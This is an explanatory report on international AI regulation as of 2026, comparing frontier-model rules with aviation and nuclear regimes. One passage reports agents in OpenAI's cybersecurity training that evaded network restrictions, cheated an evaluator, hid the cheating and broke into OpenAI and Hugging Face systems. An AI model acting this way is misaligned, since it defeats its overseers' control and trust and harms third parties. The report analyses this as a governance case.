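# International AI regulation in 2026 and its gaps on frontier-model risks

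## Frontier models, their risks and what makes a rule binding

International AI regulation consists of the treaties, domestic laws and voluntary commitments by which governments try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. For the most capable models, it is new and patchy. Most of the rules with legal consequences are domestic: a European Union regulation, statutes in a few American states, and national laws in parts of Asia. There is also a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, and a much larger number of declarations and company promises that nobody can enforce in court. The dangers these rules cover depend heavily on how companies build, use and release the models.

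### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means one model can handle many kinds of task, from translating a contract to writing software. The model itself is only a trained program, which developers combine with other software (a chat window, content filters, a web browser) to make a system people can use. Developers call such a system an agent when it can plan and carry out a long task with little supervision.

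There is no agreement on how far the definition of a frontier model should depend on danger. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for government oversight, reserved the term for highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by designing chemical weapons or evading human control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier models by capability, without a fixed number of parameters or amount of computing, and includes agents and robots built on the models.

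Either definition is adequate for research, but companies need to know whether a law applies to them before they spend money on training, and a model's capabilities become apparent only during and after training. Several laws therefore use a proxy for capability that developers can work out in advance.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It measures a total, like the litres in a tank, whereas the similar-looking FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. For most of today's large language models a simple approximation holds:

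C = 6ND

Here C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, which takes about four more.

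Take a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion):

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and below California's of 10^26. Training a model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion. The run would take about 104 days on ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

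The formula is rough. If a model activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones. 6ND also doesn't fully capture the later rounds of training in which a model learns from its own attempts. Still, a company can estimate the number beforehand and an outsider can check it. Some of the 166 experts questioned for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) liked it for these reasons, though respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system is unacceptably risky.

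### From the training run to the public download

A law can apply at different stages of a model's development and use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of these stages. It is a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from an enormous collection of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. They alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specifications. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from letting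 models compute for longer when they answer.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff might use the model to write code or run experiments without customers knowing it exists. Nothing technical requires the company to release a model, so it can keep its best one to itself. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard advanced models, especially those used internally.

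Companies often release models in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The public launch followed on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Users of a closed model like this one send requests over the internet, while the weights stay on machines the company controls. The company can watch for misuse, fix a fault for everyone at once, or cut off a customer.

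An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It need not be open source, since developers often keep the training code and data to themselves. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but open weights let a university or a small firm study one, adapt it to a neglected language or run it on private data. A release is irreversible, however, because anyone who has saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. Removing the model from hosting sites stops only casual users. A downloader can also retrain the model to strip out its safeguards, and the original developer cannot see this happening. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. At that time the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less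 than a year, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open-weight one.

### Three kinds of severe harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, and lawmakers worry most about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is largely that developers could not rule out the risk. In 2025, several of them released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not show that the models wouldn't help a novice develop such a weapon. It is hard to assess how far material obstacles still hold such a novice back.

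Harm from AI is already visible in cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine hacking frameworks, originally written for testing a client's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said AI had added speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The observed rise is also very recent. At the start of November, officials said software companies were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

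Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Definitions differ on how bad things have to get. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed, sets the bar lower in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): it is enough that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. (The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, so this is hardly a quarrel between camps.)

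The panel examined a current example, an incident at OpenAI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Bengio, speaking for the panel, said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with the developers' intentions), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

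By the stricter definition, this was not loss of control, because the activity was halted. The panel presents it as a warning about one possible route to loss of control and does not estimate the probability of anything worse. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Their evidence ended before December 2025, and the incident makes that reassurance out of date.

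Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that it presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary company liability. The panel concedes part of this, since its own immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practice. The disagreement still affects which laws are needed. If the only problem was a badly secured test, liability rules and a competent inspector could do much to address it. But if training itself can give agents goals of their own, which is the panel's graver worry, better security only delays the problem and lawmakers have to look at the training stage.

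A large accident can happen without a malicious user or an agent with goals of its own, if a system fails where failure does serious damage, such as in a power grid or a payment network. Agents raise this risk because they act by themselves, leaving people less time to catch a mistake before it does harm. Bengio and colleagues found no technique that yet ensures the reliability such settings demand. The World Internet Conference counts risks to critical systems among the three most pressing kinds and judges that they have already caused real harm to a considerable extent. The OpenAI incident is also a small example because, whatever the agents were after, a test at one company damaged the systems of another. Tucker and colleagues interpret it as mostly an industrial accident.

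### Which rules bind

A binding rule is a treaty in force or a domestic law whose breach has legal consequences. News reports tend not to distinguish between several kinds of instrument that differ greatly in legal force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | The states that have ratified it | Other parties can demand compliance, suspend their own duties after a serious breach, or go to a court or arbitrator if the states have agreed to one |
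| Treaty signed but not in force | The signatories, who must only refrain from defeating its purpose | Very little in practice |
| National statute | The companies and people it covers | Fines, court orders or lawsuits, as the statute provides |
| Executive order | Government agencies; companies only where a statute already gives the power | Action inside the government; a later president can revoke the order |
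| Political declaration | Nobody in law | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Company pledge | Nobody in law, as a rule | Bad publicity, and occasionally a claim that the company deceived its customers |

A treaty in force ranks first because a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking it. Treaties seldom bind companies directly, so a government that has ratified one normally has to pass or apply a domestic law before the treaty affects developers. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. Signature alone usually does not give that consent, and many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. The treaty in the second row ranks there because it may become binding, but today a statute with a fine attached affects a company's behaviour far more than a treaty awaiting ratification. European Union regulations belong in the statute row because they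 apply directly in every member state.

The last two rows cover much of AI diplomacy. At the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised an urgent need to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made a set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A government that ignored the declaration, or a company that ignored its commitments, would break no law unless a statute required the same thing.

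National laws can bind foreign companies, because a state has authority over what happens in its territory, including sales. A foreign carmaker has to meet local safety standards for the cars it sells in a country, wherever it builds them, and a legislature can set conditions for AI models in the same way. The state can enforce those conditions through whatever the company has within its reach, such as a subsidiary, a bank account, contracts with local customers, or access to the market itself. A company that cares about none of these can stay away, and some threaten to. National law is harder to enforce against a developer that sells nothing in the country and has no assets there. Its model can still do damage across the border, either because someone has downloaded the weights or because an agent breaks into someone else's computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

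Three questions are therefore useful for every instrument: whom it binds, at which stage of a model's life it applies, and what happens on a breach. Suppose a company trains the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the worked example, uses it internally for four months, sells access abroad and then publishes the weights. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not apply to it. A law whose duties begin at the first sale would not cover the four months of internal use, and an order to withdraw the model after the weights are published could not recover the copies. Governments look least ready to deal with breaches. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in checking compliance and holding anyone to account, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting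 incidents.

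## How nuclear energy and civil aviation came under international rules, 1944 to 1999

Civil aviation and nuclear energy have had binding international rules for most of their history, which is why people often propose similar agencies for AI. In both fields, national governments kept the power to license, so no international body certifies an airliner or permits a reactor to start. Governments built both regimes piece by piece, often after an accident or a discovered deception, and some pieces are much stronger than others.

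### Common standards and national licences in aviation

By the end of the Second World War, it was clear that airlines would soon be flying over other countries regularly. Delegates in Chicago concluded a treaty on 7 December 1944 to replace two older ones, and it took effect on 4 April 1947. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (UK Foreign Office, 1953) begins by recognising every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Article 6 forbids scheduled international services from entering a country without its permission. These two provisions give aviation rules much of their practical force, because a state that can refuse entry can also attach conditions to it. The treaty covers only civil aircraft, which excludes military, customs and police aircraft.

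The Chicago Convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. Its Council, a smaller body of elected states, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote and attaches them to the treaty as Annexes. A new standard normally takes effect within three months, without ratification, unless a majority of all members register disapproval. ICAO now manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 Annexes and six sets of procedures. Avoiding ratification lets the rules keep up with the technology to some extent, though a new standard still typically takes about two years to produce.

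ICAO's standards are obligatory, unlike its recommended practices, but Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable if it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that won't follow the amendment has 60 days to give notice. The Council then tells every other member. States cannot opt out over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply directly.

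A country may apply lower standards than ICAO's at home, but other countries don't have to accept the certificates and licences it issues or validates under them. When a Norwegian-registered airliner flies to Brazil, for example, Article 33 obliges Brazil to recognise the airworthiness certificate Norway issued and the crew licences it validated, as long as Norway's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If the aircraft fell short of an airworthiness standard when Norway certified it, Norway must list the shortcomings on the certificate, and the aircraft may then enter Brazil only with Brazilian permission.

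All this depends on states being honest and well informed about their own practice, and many weren't. Audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying differences and reporting them to ICAO, according to GlobalSpec's summary of an ICAO manual. Some governments doubted the standards' status from the start. The UK Foreign Office text records Panama's reservation that it understood the technical annexes to be recommendations only.

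Article 26 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires the country where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident to hold an inquiry, and entitles the country of registration to send observers and receive the findings. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization added the details in Annex 13, first adopted in 1951, which also lets the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft take part. Investigators must send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within a year if they can. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and blame and liability are handled in separate proceedings. The findings can then reach every airline that flies the same type of aircraft, including those in countries with no connection to the accident.

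### The audits of 1999

For about fifty years, ICAO had no regular way to check whether its members enforced the standards. Pressure to create one came at least partly from the United States. On 25 January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca Flight 52, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 people died. After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a way to assess foreign regulators.

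The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains the method. A small team, including a safety inspector and an aviation lawyer, typically spends a week with the other country's aviation authority. The team checks eight elements of oversight, such as legislation, staff training, licensing and surveillance, but doesn't assess individual airlines. A country that fails on even one element goes into Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing services to the United States but can't expand them, and an airline with no such service can't start one. Malaysia lost its Category 1 rating in November 2019, when the FAA (2019) found its authority deficient in one or more areas such as technical expertise and inspection procedures.

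ICAO followed with its own programme of voluntary assessments in 1996, after its Assembly had noted in 1992 that some members might be having difficulty with oversight. In 1998 the Assembly agreed to make audits regular and mandatory, and they started in January 1999, as ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* recounts. The first audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. Auditors can record a "significant safety concern" when a state doesn't supervise its airlines well enough to ensure they meet the standards. The finding is about the government's supervision, and the airlines may still be safe.

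ICAO can't fine a government or ground an airline because of an audit, although the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported at the time that the programme gave the organisation its first "enforcement" powers. If a state does not correct a serious failing, the secretary general takes the case to the Council, which can set a deadline and finally have the failing reported to all members. *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024) describes the organisation's enforcement functions as very limited. The Convention does have a formal dispute procedure, under which a defiant state can lose its vote and other members must close their airspace to a defiant airline. No state has ever used it over a breach of the Annex standards. Another government has to bring the case, and the Council, a political body, would decide it.

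Other countries impose the real penalty. Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines that may not operate in its territory or fly over it. The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) counts 154 airlines on the list, 126 of them because the authorities in 16 countries did not supervise them properly. In a survey published with the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would still book a listed airline.

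This kind of pressure works slowly where a government lacks money and trained inspectors. Aquilina notes that most developing states, mainly in Africa, had trouble correcting the problems auditors found, and ICAO had to add training and technical help. The European Commission removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines from its list only in June 2026, citing improvements in oversight over 20 years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

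The system also depends on the leading regulators doing their work well. A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the country responsible for the design, and other authorities usually accept that certificate after a more limited review, under agreements between the governments. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating part of the work to Boeing. Under a long-standing American arrangement, some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on the regulator's behalf, because the company has far more engineers who know the design.

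The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A later review by American and foreign regulators found that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments, so its staff had not properly assessed the whole. MCAS was not in the pilots' manuals.

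On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA warned pilots about erroneous sensor readings but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after similar activations, killing 157 people. China grounded the type on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The United States, whose certificate the others had relied on, grounded it on 13 March.

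Mutual recognition had led regulators around the world to accept one regulator's mistake. But each state still controlled its own airspace, so other governments could act before the FAA did. In December 2020 the US Congress restricted how far the FAA may delegate decisions on critical design features. The Ethiopian investigation under Annex 13 was also disputed, as American investigators objected that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

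### Safeguards on nuclear material

Nuclear energy has one set of rules against weapons and another against accidents. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation. Both may apply to the same reactor, but international inspectors have a right to enter it only for safeguards.

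The United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by the end of 1952 both it and Britain had tested bombs. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, under which countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and accept checks on how they used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being on this basis on 29 July 1957. At first it inspected only what a state had agreed to submit, often because a supplier insisted, and the state could build other plants without telling anyone.

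The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, went much further. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Parties may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards will cover the material involved. As in aviation, access to trade gives governments a reason to comply. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept comparable inspections, though they undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

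Each non-weapon state implements its duty through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends the Agency reports and the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the books with what is there. They count fuel assemblies, weigh and sample material, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. For a plant that handles material in bulk, the central calculation is

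MUF = B + I − O − E

where MUF is "material unaccounted for", B is the stock at the beginning of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is the stock that staff measure at the end. With perfect measurements and no losses or theft, the result would be zero. In practice it rarely is, so inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy to worry about.

### The significant quantity

The IAEA's answer is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amount varies with the material:

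| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The Agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. The deadline for separated plutonium is short because a state that has separated it has little left to do before building a weapon.

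The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium is a convention based on the Nagasaki bomb, which contained about 6 kg, with an allowance for losses during manufacture. Critics have argued for decades that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less. The threshold still gives inspectors a common standard, set in advance, that they can check with scales and laboratory samples.

Meeting it is harder in a large plant. Suppose a factory reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which 1% is plutonium. It handles 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the standard error of the annual balance is 1% of that, it comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion while keeping false alarms to 5%, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the standard error:

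3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

Accounts alone would therefore miss a diversion of enough material for many bombs. To compensate, inspectors balance the accounts more often, install their own instruments and watch the places where material could leave. The problem is far smaller at an ordinary power station, because the plutonium stays inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count.

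### Iraq, the Additional Protocol and North Korea

Accounting for declared nuclear material does little good if a state leaves a whole plant out of its declaration. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors regularly checked and confirmed the material it had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the war the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers of search in Iraq, and inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which the earlier checks had missed. Some of the work had taken place in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had not previously visited. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

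The Agency's board responded in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement that each state can sign. A state that signs must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces, which may reveal enrichment or reprocessing long after the equipment has gone. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline it.

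North Korea showed that detecting a violation doesn't ensure compliance. It joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Article X allows this with three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for energy aid.

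The arrangement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would withdraw from the treaty the next day. The other parties never agreed on whether the withdrawal was legally valid. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. When the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, it can suspend assistance and must report to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply. The Council had the case from 1993 but adopted its first broad sanctions only after the test. Governments failed to respond effectively even though the inspectors had warned of the problem more than a decade earlier.

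### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

Until 1986 nuclear safety was overwhelmingly a domestic matter. The IAEA published safety standards, but they did not generally bind governments. On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April. By then workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, had detected the radiation.

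On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others at once, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident may release radioactive material that crosses a border and could affect their safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and further data must follow. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the state that had the accident must judge whether the release is serious enough to report. A companion convention sets out how states can request and offer emergency help. Neither treaty regulates how reactors are built or run.

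The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a relatively weak instrument, was adopted in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and came into force in October 1996. It covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Its parties must have a licensing system and a regulator that is effectively separate from any body promoting nuclear energy. They must also improve unsafe plants or close them, but may consider their energy needs and the social and economic effects when deciding how soon to close one. This allowance mattered in the 1990s, when several eastern European countries depended on Soviet-designed reactors that worried their neighbours.

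Under this convention, each government writes a report, other parties send questions, and they all discuss the answers confidentially at a meeting held at least every three years. The convention provides for no international inspections and no penalties for a poor record. This peer review can embarrass a government and spread good practice, but its limits became obvious after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Japan had been through four review meetings while its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on the design of new plants and upgrades to old ones, but in 2015 the parties adopted a declaration with no legal force instead.

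### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The liability rules are older, and they arose partly because suppliers and insurers in the 1950s were reluctant to enter a business in which one accident could ruin them. Western European governments agreed the Paris Convention in 1960, and the IAEA sponsored the Vienna Convention, open to countries worldwide, in 1963. Both make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault, and generally make nobody else liable. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and the courts of a single country normally hear the claims.

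A victim therefore doesn't have to work out whether a valve-maker or a reactor designer was negligent. In return, the conventions let governments cap the operator's liability and set time limits for claims. The original Vienna Convention allowed caps as low as 5 million US dollars per accident, at the dollar's 1963 gold value. The arrangement benefits suppliers, and critics have long argued that it weakens their incentive to make safe equipment.

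The Soviet Union had joined neither convention before the Chernobyl accident, and it paid nothing to the other countries that suffered losses. In 1988 governments linked the two conventions with a joint protocol, so that victims in a country belonging to one could claim under the other. A 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention raised the minimum liability limit to 300 million special drawing rights (International Monetary Fund units), then worth about 400 million dollars in total, and extended the time limit for injury and death claims from 10 to 30 years. Governments also agreed in 1997 to create an international pool of extra compensation, but too few ratified that treaty for it to take effect until 2015.

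## Voluntary pledges and the Council of Europe treaty, 2023 to 2026

Governments first addressed frontier AI through voluntary pledges. They could agree on a declaration in weeks without parliamentary approval, and nobody had yet settled how to test such models for danger or what a law about them should require. Between October 2023 and May 2024, governments and companies produced three texts that lawmakers later borrowed from. Over the same period, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, but the treaty has not taken effect because too few signatories have ratified it.

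### Bletchley and Hiroshima

The G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct on 30 October 2023. The code applies to organisations that develop "advanced AI systems" but sets no threshold for what counts as advanced. It recommends eleven actions, including looking for risks before release and throughout a system's life, tracking misuse and incidents after release, reporting publicly on what each system can and cannot do, guarding model weights against theft, and disclosing how developers manage risk. Its list of dangers to consider is unusually concrete for a diplomatic text of 2023 and includes help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

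The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, to find out whether anyone followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire for developers, and about 20 organisations published answers that year. The OECD doesn't audit these self-reported answers, so they are mainly evidence of what companies are prepared to claim.

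The Bletchley Declaration, issued on 1 November 2023, was much vaguer. Twenty-eight governments, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together while each made its own policies, a commitment loose enough to be hard to break. There were still practical results. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test models, and the governments backed the scientific review that Bengio chairs.

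Leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers had not given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies still decided which models to submit for testing and when.

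### The promises at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The summit defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A model can therefore drop out of the commitments as newer models surpass it.

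Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must also explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company must not develop or deploy the model. Companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.

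Each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, and nobody outside the company has the power to declare a breach. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025, for instance, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Companies may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information.

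Most of the best-known signatories published frameworks, some of them late. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and finished it in August 2025. That same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Outsiders rarely see companies' internal tests, so it is harder to establish whether any company has stuck to its thresholds when that was expensive.

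Governments promised less at Seoul than the companies did. Ten countries and the European Union joined the leaders' statement, *The Seoul Declaration*, which mostly reaffirmed the Bletchley agenda (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In a separate statement the next day, a larger group of ministers recognised that a model able "to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks, and pledged to work with companies on safeguards (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). China attended in person but did not sign the ministers' statement.

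Bengio welcomed the companies' pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024). Some such measures have since followed, and they use the pledge's central idea, a safety framework. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most capable models for one, and California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026. The pledge probably made these laws easier to pass, because companies had already accepted that such a document was reasonable and many had written one.

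### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe began working on AI in 2019, before frontier models drew much political attention. Its expert committee favoured a framework convention, a treaty that states broad principles and leaves the details to each party. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the reasoning was that detailed duties might be premature, and that rigid ones might obstruct innovation or deter states from joining. The 46 member states then negotiated the text with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

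The earlier pledges had some influence on the treaty. Its Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Hiroshima code among the texts negotiators took into account, and the Bletchley Declaration among those that inspired them. But the dangers the report discusses at length are mostly discrimination, intrusive surveillance, disinformation and unfair official decisions.

The convention obliges each party to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are consistent with democracy, the rule of law and the human rights the party already has to protect. It creates no new human rights. It sets out seven principles for meeting this obligation, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It also imposes procedural duties. When an AI system has substantially informed a decision affecting someone's rights, that person should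 be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision.

Article 16, on risk management, requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and again after significant changes. Each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself which uses warrant one.

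This wording could cover frontier risks. A biological attack, for example, would violate the right to life on a large scale. Under the Explanatory Report, governments should weigh how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. The report also recommends that systems significantly affecting people's rights have built-in constraints they cannot override. But the treaty names no dangerous capabilities and sets no compute or other threshold. Stoyanova argues that the absence of risk categories reflects the treaty's higher level of abstraction and need not weaken its obligations. That may be true in a human-rights court, where judges are used to applying broad principles, but Article 16 would give an engineer very little help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

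The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, have written HUDERIA, a method for carrying out such assessments. It is voluntary, and countries outside the treaty can use it too.

### Follow-up without penalties

Once the convention is in force, each party must submit a report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to implement the treaty. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss problems, exchange information and make non-binding recommendations. Each party must also have at least one independent, properly resourced domestic body to oversee compliance.

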